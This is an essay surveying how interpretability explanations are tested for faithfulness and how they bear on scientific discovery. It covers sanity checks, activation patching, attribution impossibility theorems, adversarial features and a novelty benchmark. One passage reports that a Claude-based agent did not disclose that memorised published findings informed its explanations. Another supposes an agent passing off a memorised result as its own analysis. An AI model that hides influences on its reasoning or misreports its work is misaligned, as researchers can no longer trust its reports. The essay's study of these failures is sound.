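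Redundant evidence can make comprehensiveness and sufficiency conflict, even when the altered inputs are realistic. For example, a model might give a disease probability of 0.90 whenever a scan shows at least one of two signs. Suppose a scan shows both, and an explanation marks only the sign on the left. Removing that sign leaves the probability at 0.90, so comprehensiveness is 0 and the explanation looks worthless. Keeping only that sign also gives 0.90, so sufficiency is 0 and the explanation looks perfect. An explanation that marks only the sign on the right gets the same scores.

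Discovering the "at least one" rule requires removing both signs together. This is easy with two features, but 30 features have over a billion possible combinations, too many to try on a large model.

### Randomising the weights

A check that takes much less work is to replace the model's weights with random numbers and see whether the explanation changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test with a simple example in which the model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the explanation is its gradient, (w₁, w₂). Randomizing the weights changes this explanation, as it should, because the weights hold what the model has learned. By contrast, a program that traced the outlines of objects in a photograph would draw the same picture whatever the weights were.

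The researchers randomised all of a real network's weights at once, then cumulatively layer by layer, and then one layer at a time with the others intact, comparing the heat maps before and after. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also describes a companion test, which checks whether the maps differ between a model trained on correct labels and one trained on shuffled labels. According to this review, the original researchers found that some methods that had done well on other metrics, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, were independent of both the model's weights and its training data.

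Later research suggested that the failures were less clear-cut. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome depends on how researchers randomise the weights, and suggests that randomising may just make gradients noisier. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the task. The researchers made images containing several objects and trained one model to classify them by a digit and another by a shape. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient method both passed on this task, so the check gave no reason to prefer either.

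The original test may have been unfair to some methods. If a photograph contains one large object, the maps for trained and untrained networks might both highlight it, and so look alike even if the method was sensitive to the weights.

Passing the test is also weak evidence, by itself, that a map explains the model. A program that seeded a random number generator with the model's weights and used it to colour the pixels would pass, because its map would change completely whenever the weights changed, but the map would explain nothing about the model.

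### Intervening on internal activations

Changing the input can show which evidence matters, but an explanation may also describe what happens between input and output. For example, Lomasov and colleagues detected human chess concepts in a network's activations. This shows that the information is present, but the network might never use it.

Activation patching tests whether it does. In the task with two names from the previous section, a sentence says that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, and the model should supply "Mary". Haklay and colleagues describe the procedure, which their agent used to study each component:

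1. Run the model on the original sentence and record its output.
2. Run it on a different sentence, such as one where Mary gives the drink, and save the activations of one component at a chosen word.
3. Run the original sentence again, replacing that component's activations with the saved ones.

If the probability of "Mary" drops sharply, the component carries information that the model uses to choose the name. If it doesn't change, the component may be irrelevant, or another component may carry the same information, which is the problem of redundant evidence again. The replacement activations come from a real input, but combining them with activations from another sentence can put the network in a state that no sentence would produce.

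Schut and colleagues intervened more directly on AlphaZero by amplifying concept vectors. Researchers often do something similar with sparse autoencoder features to see whether the model's behaviour changes as a feature's name would suggest.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this can go wrong. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, and the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one. Different features can also influence the same behaviour, and there is no principled way to tell which is the real mechanism. In one case the paper cites, researchers used chat conversations to find a feature for refusing requests, but it did not generalise when the same model received ordinary web text.

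Even a reliable effect can have more than one explanation. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data mentions male doctors but no female doctors or other men. One neuron makes the model use the masculine form in Spanish. The neuron might represent "doctor", meaning the model infers gender from profession, or it might represent "male". Patching the neuron changes the output under both explanations, and every training example fits both. Distinguishing them requires a new kind of sentence, such as one about a female doctor.

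The same problem would arise if someone found a direction in AlphaGo's activations that seemed to represent influence over the centre. The direction might instead track some other feature that usually accompanies central influence in strong games. To test this, researchers would need positions where one is present without the other, and they might not know what that other feature is.

### Models with a known mechanism

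So far, nobody has had an independent record of what the model computes. Researchers can get one by building a model with a known mechanism or by restricting what a model can use. They can then check whether an explanation method's findings match that record.

DeYoung and colleagues did a simple version of this with two-stage models. One network selects part of the text, and a second network makes the prediction from that part alone, so they regard the selected text as a faithful explanation by construction. On a dataset of factual claims, the two-stage model scored 0.877, about the same as an ordinary model's 0.870. On film reviews, it scored 0.860 against the ordinary model's 0.970, so the restriction can reduce performance substantially.

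The guarantee covers only the second network. Nothing explains why the first network selected those words, and the selection might encode the answer in a way people would miss. If the first network passed on a comma for every positive review and a full stop for every negative one, the second could learn the code and predict well. DeYoung and colleagues note that their reasoning assumes the two networks are independent.

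The images with digits and shapes are a looser example. A model that classifies them accurately by digit must use the digit, so a good heat map should highlight it. But researchers infer this from the task and the model's accuracy, rather than building the mechanism into the weights.

A known rule in the data can be misleading. Suppose feature x₁ is a useful signal plus noise, and feature x₂ measures only that noise. A model can recover the signal exactly by computing x₁ − x₂. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction despite having no statistical association with the answer.

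*Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that many popular methods, including SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, assign some importance to suppressor variables, and treats this as a fault. It is a fault if people take "important" to mean "associated with the disease", but it describes the model correctly, since the model does subtract x₂. A test that marked the explanation wrong because x₂ isn't associated with the disease would penalise an accurate description of the model.

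Known mechanisms are still useful for exposing methods that fail on easy cases. They are less reassuring about superhuman systems because people can only build in mechanisms they understand. A method that recovers one can find human ideas, but it might still miss anything in M minus H.

### What feature attribution cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of feature attribution methods cannot reliably answer some of the questions people use them for. These methods give each feature of an input a number for its contribution to the output. The class includes SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of other features, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input.

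Both methods are complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average f(baseline).

Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution is what it would be if its function were the whole model.

The theorem is about what happens when someone changes a feature within some range around its current value. Would raising an applicant's income raise or lower their credit score, for instance? A user looks at the attributions and chooses between two possible answers. Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the user is right when each of the two answers is true, in the worst case over all models of the kind in question. The result is

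sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A coin toss achieves exactly 1, so the attributions guarantee nothing better than guessing.

Suppose a model f has one feature, with baseline 0 and current value 1, and that f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. Completeness fixes the feature's attribution at f(1) − f(0) = 1. But as the feature increases past 1, the output could be rising, or it could be falling from an earlier peak above 1. The attribution is 1 in both cases, so the user can't tell from it whether to increase the feature.

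The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bends outside it, as ordinary neural networks of moderate size are. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but a point on a Go board has only three states, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover AlphaGo.

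Bilodeau and colleagues show that attributions can also mislead for simple models and trained networks. This answers the fair objection that a guarantee over all possible models is too much to ask, because training might never produce the models that break it. For a family of very simple curves, they show that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time on average. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

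Several things escape the theorem. If the model is linear, these methods recover its behaviour exactly. If the user only cares about an extremely small change, the gradient gives the right answer. And a user with a precise question can skip attribution and query the model repeatedly. For the question of whether a feature affects the output at all, Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries never raise a false alarm and detect an effect with probability at least

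1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where ε is the size of effect that matters, δ is the size of the change to the feature, and L limits how steeply the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance of detecting the effect. Testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the cost grows exponentially with the number of features.

The theorem also shows why completeness is a poor measure of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a test of whether the attributions add up to the change in output, and notes that complete methods pass it trivially. In the example with one feature, the attribution passes but doesn't show whether the output is rising or falling.

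*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that redundant features impose a different limit. If income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, a credit model can rely mainly on either. Retraining it from a different random start can change which one ranks as more important, up to half the time for interchangeable features. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings of this kind. The paper concludes that no ranking can at once be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, where "complete" now means ranking every feature without ties.

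The preprint should be read with some caution because it describes Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when SHAP has both properties. The instability is still plausible, and anyone can check for it by retraining a model. Instability doesn't make the individual rankings unfaithful, because each may correctly describe the model it came from. Averaging over many models gives a more stable ranking, but that ranking no longer describes any one of them.

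### Grading whole families of methods

Lee and colleagues ask whether interpretability methods are scientific enough to use for evaluating models. They set three standards. A claim is falsifiable if a test could prove it wrong, reproducible if the same mechanism turns up across runs and survives small changes, and predictive if it anticipates what the model will do in new conditions. They grade four families of methods:

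| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottlenecks make a model first predict expert-defined concepts and then base its output on them. Probing trains a small classifier to detect a concept in a model's activations.

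No method gets three yeses. Lee and colleagues don't give a scoring rule, though, so it isn't clear how much evidence separates a "maybe" from a "no", and another researcher couldn't easily repeat the grading. Some grades have good support. For example, Lee and colleagues cite research in which sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features, which is a direct failure of reproducibility. But they hardly discuss probing, even though it gets the table's only "yes" for reproducibility.

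Lee and colleagues' "no" for attention's falsifiability seems wrong. The claim that a model relied on the words with the most attention can easily be tested by removing those words. When DeYoung and colleagues did this on the dataset of factual claims, comprehensiveness was 0.037 for attention and 0.034 for random scores. The claim could do badly on this test only because it was falsifiable, as was the "previous-token head" label that Haklay and colleagues checked. Lee and colleagues may mean that researchers often present attention maps without making a testable claim, which is a reasonable complaint about the researchers.

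The table omits activation patching and feature attribution, so its conclusion doesn't cover every method. Grading individual claims would also make more sense, because "this neuron represents doctors" and "removing this neuron lowers the probability of the masculine form by half" can come from the same experiment, and the second is much easier to prove wrong.

### When a model writes its own explanation

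Researchers can test a language model's written reasons much as they test a heat map. They change something that might affect the answer, then check whether the answer changes and whether the reasons mention what they changed.

Suppose researchers add a misleading hint to 100 questions, and the model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of them. If its reasons mention the hint in 12 of those 40 cases, its disclosure rate is 30%. Some answers would have changed anyway, so the researchers need to rerun the questions without the hint. A high disclosure rate would show only that the model discloses this kind of influence, because the test can't detect influences that nobody thought to vary.

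A 2026 experiment by Haklay and colleagues comes close to such a test, although they designed it to study memorisation. Their Claude-based agent ended each analysis by describing a component and summarising the experimental evidence for that description. Claude could already recite the published findings on the task with two names, but it did not mention recognising the task during the analysis. Most of its explanations also avoided the published terminology, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect that memory had influenced them.

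The agent's accuracy fell when the researchers scrambled most of its experimental data, so the evidence it cited affected its answers. Memory could also have contributed to them.

A sharper test would make the agent's memory and its experimental evidence support different answers. Haklay and colleagues could already swap the weights of two attention heads. If they swapped two heads with different functions and gave the agent the altered model, the published description of each head would no longer be correct. An agent that relied on its experiments should notice the change. If it repeated the published description and cited the experiments as its reason, its explanation would be unfaithful. This test would not require an expert to judge how convincing the explanation sounded.

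## From a fact about the model to a claim about the world

An explanation can describe a model perfectly without showing why the evidence the model uses is associated with the right answer. Suppose a model predicts a disease from scans, and tests confirm the explanation that it relies on a faint texture near the edge of an organ. That explanation is equally faithful whether the texture is early damage to the tissue or comes from the scanner at a hospital that treats the sickest patients.

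Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, distinguishes what a machine used to reach a result from why it used it. Interpretability methods can help answer the first question. Mengaldo leaves the second to scientists, who would compare the machine's evidence with what they already know and investigate the differences. The proposal assumes that the model has learned something causal about the phenomenon. Mengaldo acknowledges that it may have found spurious correlations instead, which could mislead scientists. When a pattern is unfamiliar, we mainly want to find out whether that assumption is true.

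Doctors had the same problem in the nineteenth century. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (McCormick, 2026) discusses the miasma theory, which held that bad air causes disease. Foul smells, damp and poor drainage did predict outbreaks, and cleaning up often improved health. A faithful explanation of a model trained on the records of the time might well have highlighted smell. But filth also spreads microbes, so the germ theory fitted the same records, and more records of the same kind would not necessarily have settled which theory was right. Researchers needed evidence that distinguished the two, such as comparisons of cholera among people with different water sources.

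### Link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan uses "link uncertainty" to mean a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is about. She argues that link uncertainty, rather than the opacity of neural networks, is the main obstacle to understanding the world with them.

Her first example is a transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. This rule lets a coin stay where it is in the minority, but the board still ends up segregated. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation because it describes one way that segregation could arise. Whether a real city became segregated this way depends on why people there moved, which studying the coins can't show. Researchers tested the idea on real populations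 only many years later, and found limited support for it.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or healthy. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link is strong.

The second, called Deep Patient, predicts future illnesses from medical records. It was unexpectedly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of testing doesn't distinguish the people who will develop it. This suggests that the model's predictions partly reflected doctors' decisions to order tests, so the link between facts about the model and claims about the world is weaker here.

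The third network predicted sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it correctly picked which of two people identified as gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormone exposure before birth affects sexual orientation. But they also noted that many of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of profile pictures. Hormone exposure before birth doesn't explain those features, so the network's accuracy gave the theory very little support.

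The third case also reveals a weakness in Sullivan's argument. People could reject the inference about hormones partly because they knew that the network was using grooming, which is a fact about the model. Räz and Beisbart, whom Boge and Mosig (2025) quote in *Put it to the Test*, raise a similar objection. They accept that an opaque network can help us understand a subject better in a weak sense, but not that it lets us explain why something happens. They argue that researchers can explain this only if they know which features the network picks up and how it combines them. Sullivan grants part of this, since she accepts that heat maps can expose a classifier that distinguishes dogs from wolves by the snow in the background.

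Boge and Mosig take a position in between. They think we need to know what information a network has learned, but not how it stores or processes it. Particle physicists have tested what a network has learned without looking inside it. Adding certain physical quantities to the training data hardly improved the network, but its performance collapsed when they statistically removed the information about those quantities. The network must therefore have been deriving that information from the original data. Like the tests on models with a built-in mechanism, this one is limited to things people already know about.

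A strong link may not be enough either. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, learned from about 170,000 known structures, and Boge and Mosig don't dispute its connection to the evidence. But AlphaFold2 gives no mechanism for why proteins fold as they do. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) concludes that Sullivan has misidentified the obstacle. Networks learn from real data, so they already have an empirical connection to the world that Schelling's coins lacked. For Jensen, the obstacle is that people don't know the causal mechanism behind the patterns, which he calls mechanism uncertainty.

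Jensen's account fits AlphaFold2 better than Sullivan's does. The connection to disease is less clearly secure for Deep Patient, because some of its patterns may reflect how doctors behave. The two terms at least suggest different research. A researcher worried about the link would check whether the pattern is about the disease, perhaps with records from a hospital that orders tests differently, while one worried about the mechanism would accept the pattern and look for its cause.

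How much evidence a claim needs also depends on the consequences of being wrong. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the risk of error raises the standard for validating a model against the world. Weak evidence that the two match might justify another experiment but not a new treatment.

### Using an opaque model to find ideas

The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that scientists can avoid much of this problem by not treating a model's output as a finding. Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery (how someone arrives at an idea) from the context of justification (the reasons for believing it). If scientists use a network only to decide where to look, they have to justify what they find there but not the network's output.

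One of Duede's cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and its signature, a number that comes from its algebraic description. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric quantities, and it was correct about 78% of the time, which suggested that a connection existed. They then measured how strongly each quantity affected the predictions, and three stood out. They used these three to propose a relationship, then constructed knots that violated it and proved a corrected version. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so misleading measurements would have wasted the mathematicians' time but not led to a false theorem.

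Another case is predicting where aftershocks happen. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and a network scored 0.85 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network's success suggested that the theory was missing something, but didn't show what it was. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in those predictions. That is still a result about the network, and the three quantities have to predict real aftershocks to support a theory of earthquakes.

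Duede's argument works best where people can check an idea easily and conclusively, and mathematics is unusually good for this. A clinical trial can take years. If doctors relying on an unfaithful explanation pursue ten false leads for every real one, its errors matter even though trials would eventually reveal them. The argument also doesn't help when someone needs the output itself, such as a diagnosis this afternoon.

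### Predictive features that people cannot see

The mathematicians could follow up the lead from the network because it involved quantities they had already defined. But a network may also rely on patterns that people can't recognise even when shown them. The best evidence for this comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. In a well-known one, a network classifies a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for people to notice.

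Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that this apparent error often arises because networks use some patterns that are highly predictive but brittle and incomprehensible to people. They call these patterns non-robust features.

For example, suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, and a fine pattern makes certain pixels one level brighter in almost every photograph of a cat and one level darker in almost every photograph of a dog. The pattern would be an excellent way to tell cats from dogs, although nobody would see it. Brightening those pixels by two levels in a photograph of a dog would make this feature indicate a cat.

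The central experiment tests whether such features carry real information:

1. Take a photograph of a dog and alter it slightly until a trained network classifies it as a cat.
2. Label the altered photograph "cat", although people still see a dog.
3. Train a new network using only photographs altered and labelled in this way.
4. Test the new network on ordinary photographs.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes the networks trained on the altered images as generalising well to new, natural images. If the alterations had only exploited random flaws in the first network, the second should have learned nothing useful about cats, and with ten equally common classes it would have been right about 10% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues also removed the non-robust features from the training images. Networks trained on these images were harder to fool but less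 accurate on natural images, so the invisible patterns had been contributing to accuracy.

This is strong evidence that the features are more than errors in one network, but much weaker evidence that they are properties of cats and dogs. The test photographs came from the same kind of collection as the training photographs, so a quirk in how someone gathered or processed the images could be present in both and predict the labels as well as a real property of the animals would.

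*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that there are different kinds of non-robust feature. Some respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but occur together with patterns that people recognise. Others respond to artefacts of the dataset that are unrelated to those recognisable patterns. If this is right, researchers have to ask whether each non-robust feature is real, because there is no single answer for all of them.

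*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the original interpretation more directly. It points out that Ilyas and colleagues extracted their features from supervised networks, which learn from labelled examples. A feature might be useful only to networks trained this way. A good check would be to test whether it also helps networks that learn by other methods, though a feature that passed could still be a quirk of the dataset.

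The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks the choice between errors and real features leaves out artefacts, which are patterns that arise from the way a system processes its input. He proposes that we need a theory of them. *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* describes an early hypothesis that networks were too sensitive to fine detail. Removing noise or rotating the image defeated some attacks, including ones like the panda, but researchers then found more resilient attacks that used nonsense images or added apparently meaningless patches.

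A network's feature could be a reliable predictor without being a property of the thing in the picture. Lens flare, for example, puts bright rings in a photograph taken towards the sun. A photographer who knows how lenses work can use the rings to infer where the sun is, but without that knowledge they might be mistaken for objects in the sky. Working out whether a feature is a property of the thing pictured requires knowing how the network and the camera produce such patterns, which can't be learned from the network's accuracy.

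People may also recognise more of these patterns than the word "incomprehensible" suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes research in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image, and did much better than chance on most of the images. Replying to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues credited commentators with helping to visualise useful non-robust features. So people could later be able to at least describe a feature that nobody recognises today.

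### Whether a track record is enough

Even if nobody can say what a feature is, we might trust predictions that use it because they have been right so often. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Most people trust a thermometer on this basis. Duede argues that trust in deep learning doesn't reduce to trust in instruments or experts, so it needs its own justification.

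The argument matters most in medicine. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus. London, the leading reliabilist, argues that medicine's knowledge of causes is still at an early stage, and that rigorous testing is often more dependable than the theories people offer to explain the results. Doctors prescribe paracetamol and metformin without fully knowing how they work. Floridi, on the other side, wants to add explicability to the basic principles of medical ethics.

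Critics reply that a model's record may not carry over to a new setting. In an example that Blackman and Veerapen quote, a model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images that it couldn't grade. The example is a good reason to test models where people will use them, but it gives little support for requiring explanations, because the problem was the lighting and a heat map wouldn't have fixed it. Blackman and Veerapen make a similar point, that a model with a sensible-looking explanation can still be wrong.

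The history of scurvy is a stronger case for explanation. According to Boge and Mosig, the naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured the disease, in what many regard as medicine's first controlled trial. In 1797 the British navy gave every sailor a daily ration. For more than a century afterwards, the remedy sometimes failed, and nobody knew why. People had boiled the juice, stored it in copper, or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, all of which made it less effective. Once researchers identified vitamin C in the 1930s, they could explain the failures and make the vitamin cheaply.

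Lind's evidence justified giving sailors lemons, but it didn't show which changes to the lemons would matter. A model's track record is limited in the same way. It supports predictions about cases like the ones already tested, but people need some idea of why the model works to know which cases are alike.

Blackman and Veerapen conclude that explanations aren't necessary when a clinician makes the decision and can draw on other evidence, though they find the case against fully autonomous black boxes compelling. Their conclusion is reasonable for most current medicine, but it becomes less reassuring as systems improve, because a clinician who is usually less accurate than the model will find it harder to know when to overrule it.

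### When a convincing mechanism is wrong

Supporters of explanation also argue that an unexplained correlation found by a model may reflect a real relationship in the body that no doctor knew about, and that an explanation could reveal it. Sceptics answer that medicine has often suffered from explanations that were plausible but wrong.

Blackman and Veerapen quote two examples from the sceptics. Doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs to prevent abnormal heart rhythms. Abnormal rhythms can kill, so suppressing them should have saved lives, but the drugs increased deaths from abnormal rhythms. Surgeons also long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

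The first example applies to explanations of AI systems. Suppose a model predicts death after a heart attack partly from abnormal heart rhythms. Its predictions could be accurate, and an explanation that identified the rhythms as a factor in them could be completely faithful. A doctor who concluded that suppressing the rhythms with those drugs would save lives could still have killed patients, because the model's data on people with abnormal rhythms would not have shown the effect of taking the drugs.

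The mistake in these cases was to treat a plausible mechanism as a substitute for a trial, not to look for a mechanism. An unexplained correlation needs a trial too, so the two sides disagree less about discovery than the quotations suggest. Boge and Mosig argue similarly, from the philosophy of science, that anyone who uses explanations of AI to explain the world should make them testable, like other scientific explanations.

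### Illusions of understanding

Someone who reads a faithful explanation may feel they understand the phenomenon, when they have only learned what the model uses. Messeri and Crockett, whom Mengaldo quotes, warn that AI can "bind to our cognitive limitations" and hold back scientific understanding while promising to improve it. Mengaldo shares the concern but thinks explaining models is part of the remedy. It could be, but a persuasive explanation could also make the problem worse.

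McCormick describes how this can happen with language models. Many mechanisms may fit the same data, but a language model tends to present one fluent account, which readers take to be better supported than it is. McCormick calls this narrative collapse. Listing several possible causes doesn't necessarily prevent it. Readers also need to know which causes are incompatible, what each one assumes, and what evidence would distinguish them.

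An eloquent explanation cannot settle a question that the data leave open. Suppose two mechanisms fit the data equally well but imply different answers to a question, and a method that uses only the data gives the first answer with probability p. If the first mechanism is true, the method is wrong with probability 1 − p. If the second is true, it is wrong with probability at least p. Either p or 1 − p is at least 1/2, so in the worst case the method does no better than a coin toss.

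McCormick illustrates this with Gregor Mendel's peas. When Mendel crossed hybrid plants that had round, yellow peas, the offspring came in four types:

| Offspring | Expected share |
|---|---|
| Round and yellow | 9/16 |
| Round and green | 3/16 |
| Wrinkled and yellow | 3/16 |
| Wrinkled and green | 1/16 |

Mendel proposed that each plant inherits one factor for shape and one for colour from each parent. A rival explanation ignores the parents and treats shape and colour as two weighted coin flips, with a 3/4 chance of round and a 3/4 chance of yellow. It predicts the same shares as Mendel's (for example, 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 round and yellow), so no number of further offspring from this cross could tell the two apart. Crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled, green plant can, because Mendel's theory then predicts 1/4 of each type, while the coin flips still give 9/16 round and yellow.

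McCormick also trained small networks on simulated peas and asked them about a cross between a round, yellow plant and a wrinkled, green one. The measure of disagreement was

spread = average over networks of Σ |network's probability − average probability|,

where the sum is over the four types of offspring. Among the networks that predicted best, the spread was 0.095 when they had seen only the first kind of cross and 0.029 when they had also seen other crosses with labels. The improvement isn't surprising, since the second group had seen the relevant cross in training. The first figure is more interesting. Two completely different predictions would be 2 apart, so these networks already agreed fairly closely about a cross they had never seen. Agreement between models can therefore add to an illusion of understanding.

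The pea example suggests how to detect one. Researchers could give one group a true explanation, another a false but equally fluent explanation, and a third no explanation. They would then ask everyone how well they understand the phenomenon and have them predict what happens in new situations. Rival explanations must give different predictions for these situations. Someone who believed the coin-flip explanation would predict the original cross perfectly and go wrong only on the cross with the wrinkled, green plant.

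If an explanation makes people more confident but no better at these predictions, it has produced an illusion of understanding. A rise in confidence alone isn't enough to show an illusion, because people who have learned something should become more confident. A wrong answer doesn't show one either if the person knew they were guessing.

The experiment suggested earlier for move 37 could test for this if players had to choose the better play instead of guessing AlphaGo's. It would need positions where gaining influence over the centre and some rival reason for the move would lead to different plays. Players who had read the explanation might feel much surer of why AlphaGo's move worked, but still choose no better than players who hadn't.

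## Establishing that a pattern is new

An explanation can describe the model faithfully and be true of the world without telling people anything they didn't already know. A claim that a system has found a new pattern can mean that the pattern is new to the person using the system, to experts in the field, to the published record, or to the system's training data.

Suppose a model predicts heart attacks from chest scans, and an explanation shows that it relies on a faint line beside one artery. The doctor using the model has never heard of the line, and a search of the journals finds nothing about it. But technicians at two hospitals have known about the line for years and mention it in their notes. The pattern is new to the doctor and unpublished, but already known in the expert community. If the model was also trained on hospital notes, it may have learned the pattern from them instead of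 finding it in the scans.

Machine-unique knowledge, M minus H, has to be new to experts, because H includes what people know but haven't published. Researchers usually check the published record instead, since they can search it. Experts can also be unaware of published results. Mendel's results on peas, for example, were in print for more than thirty years before most biologists noticed them.

A pattern that is absent from a system's training data may still be known to people. Its absence shows only that the system did not copy it from that data. AlphaZero was trained without human games, yet researchers found concepts in its activations that human chess players already knew.

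### Counting new moves in Go

Professional Go is unusually well documented, because the moves of thousands of official games survive. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used this record to study how players changed after programs overtook them, analysing more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021.

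To measure the quality of a decision, they had a superhuman Go program estimate the player's chance of winning after the move actually played, and again after the move the program would have chosen. In simplified form,

loss = chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the player's move.

If the program's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's decision loses 3 percentage points. A smaller loss means a better decision. The comparisons involved 58 billion hypothetical game patterns.

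A move counted as novel if it had not been played before. The comparison has to include the moves leading up to it, because players have put stones on every point of the board many times.

Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played novel moves more often, and those moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs may have prompted players to break with traditional strategies and explore new moves.

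These results don't by themselves show whether players are exploring or copying. If a professional studies the opening a program plays most often and then uses it in a tournament, the move may be new to the record of human games even though it was copied from the program. Copied moves also tend to score well on the quality measure, because it is based on a program's evaluations and professionals now train with similar programs.

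Moves that differ from the program's choice are more informative than moves that match it. If the differing moves improve as well, players can't just be repeating the recommended move, although they may be applying ideas they learned from a program in other positions. The clearest sign of new human thinking would be a move that programs rated poorly at first and rated highly only after a much longer search.

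### Checking against a frozen literature

In games, researchers can compare a system's patterns with records of human play, as Schut and colleagues did to compute a novelty score for AlphaZero's chess concepts. In science, they have to search a literature that keeps growing, so a claim that was new when a system made it may no longer be new when someone checks. One solution is to compare the claim only with work published by a fixed date.

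*TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that does this for AI agents that analyse scientific data. It has 40 tasks, each based on a peer-reviewed study published between 2018 and 2024. An agent receives a neutral research goal, the data, a description of the variables, and a literature cutoff before the study's publication. It does not see the study or its findings. It then analyses the data and reports any conclusions it draws.

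A second language model grades each claim on 29 items, giving each item a completion level c of 0, 0.5 or 1. The claim's score is

Q = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₂₉c₂₉,

where the weights w add up to 100. The items fall into six groups. The last column gives the range of average scores for four coding agents, all running on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| What the items measure | Items | Points | Share of points earned |
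|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that others can trace and check | 8 | 45 | 78–81% |
| Robustness to changes in data or method | 5 | 15 | 9–14% |
| Controls and rival explanations | 5 | 15 | 11–16% |
| Whether the claim holds on other data | 4 | 10 | 0–0.4% |
| Novelty | 2 | 10 | 83–87% |
| Falsifiability | 5 | 5 | 29–33% |

One novelty item awards up to 4 points for forming the claim from the data and using outside material only for background and comparison. The other awards up to 6 points for adding an object, relation, result or boundary to the literature published before the cutoff. A claim that fully meets the first standard and half meets the second gets 4 + 3 = 7 points.

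The cutoff makes the comparison repeatable, but it can't establish that a claim is new to the training data. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, may have been trained on the studies the tasks come from. If an agent reproduced a 2021 finding from its training data and presented it as the result of its own analysis, the finding would still count as an addition to the older literature, and the agent might get all 10 points. The benchmark paper acknowledges this and claims only that the answers never entered the agent's workspace. The grading model's judgments also haven't yet been compared with those of human experts.

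*TruthInsightBench* also grades whether agents discover and validate a pattern on separate data. An agent that searches a dataset for patterns will find some that fit by luck, so the same dataset is a poor test of them. Of the 10 points available, an agent earns 2 for having data that played no part in choosing the claim, 3 for running the planned analysis on new data, 3 for fixing the criteria before seeing the new results, and 2 for letting nothing from validation leak back into the search.

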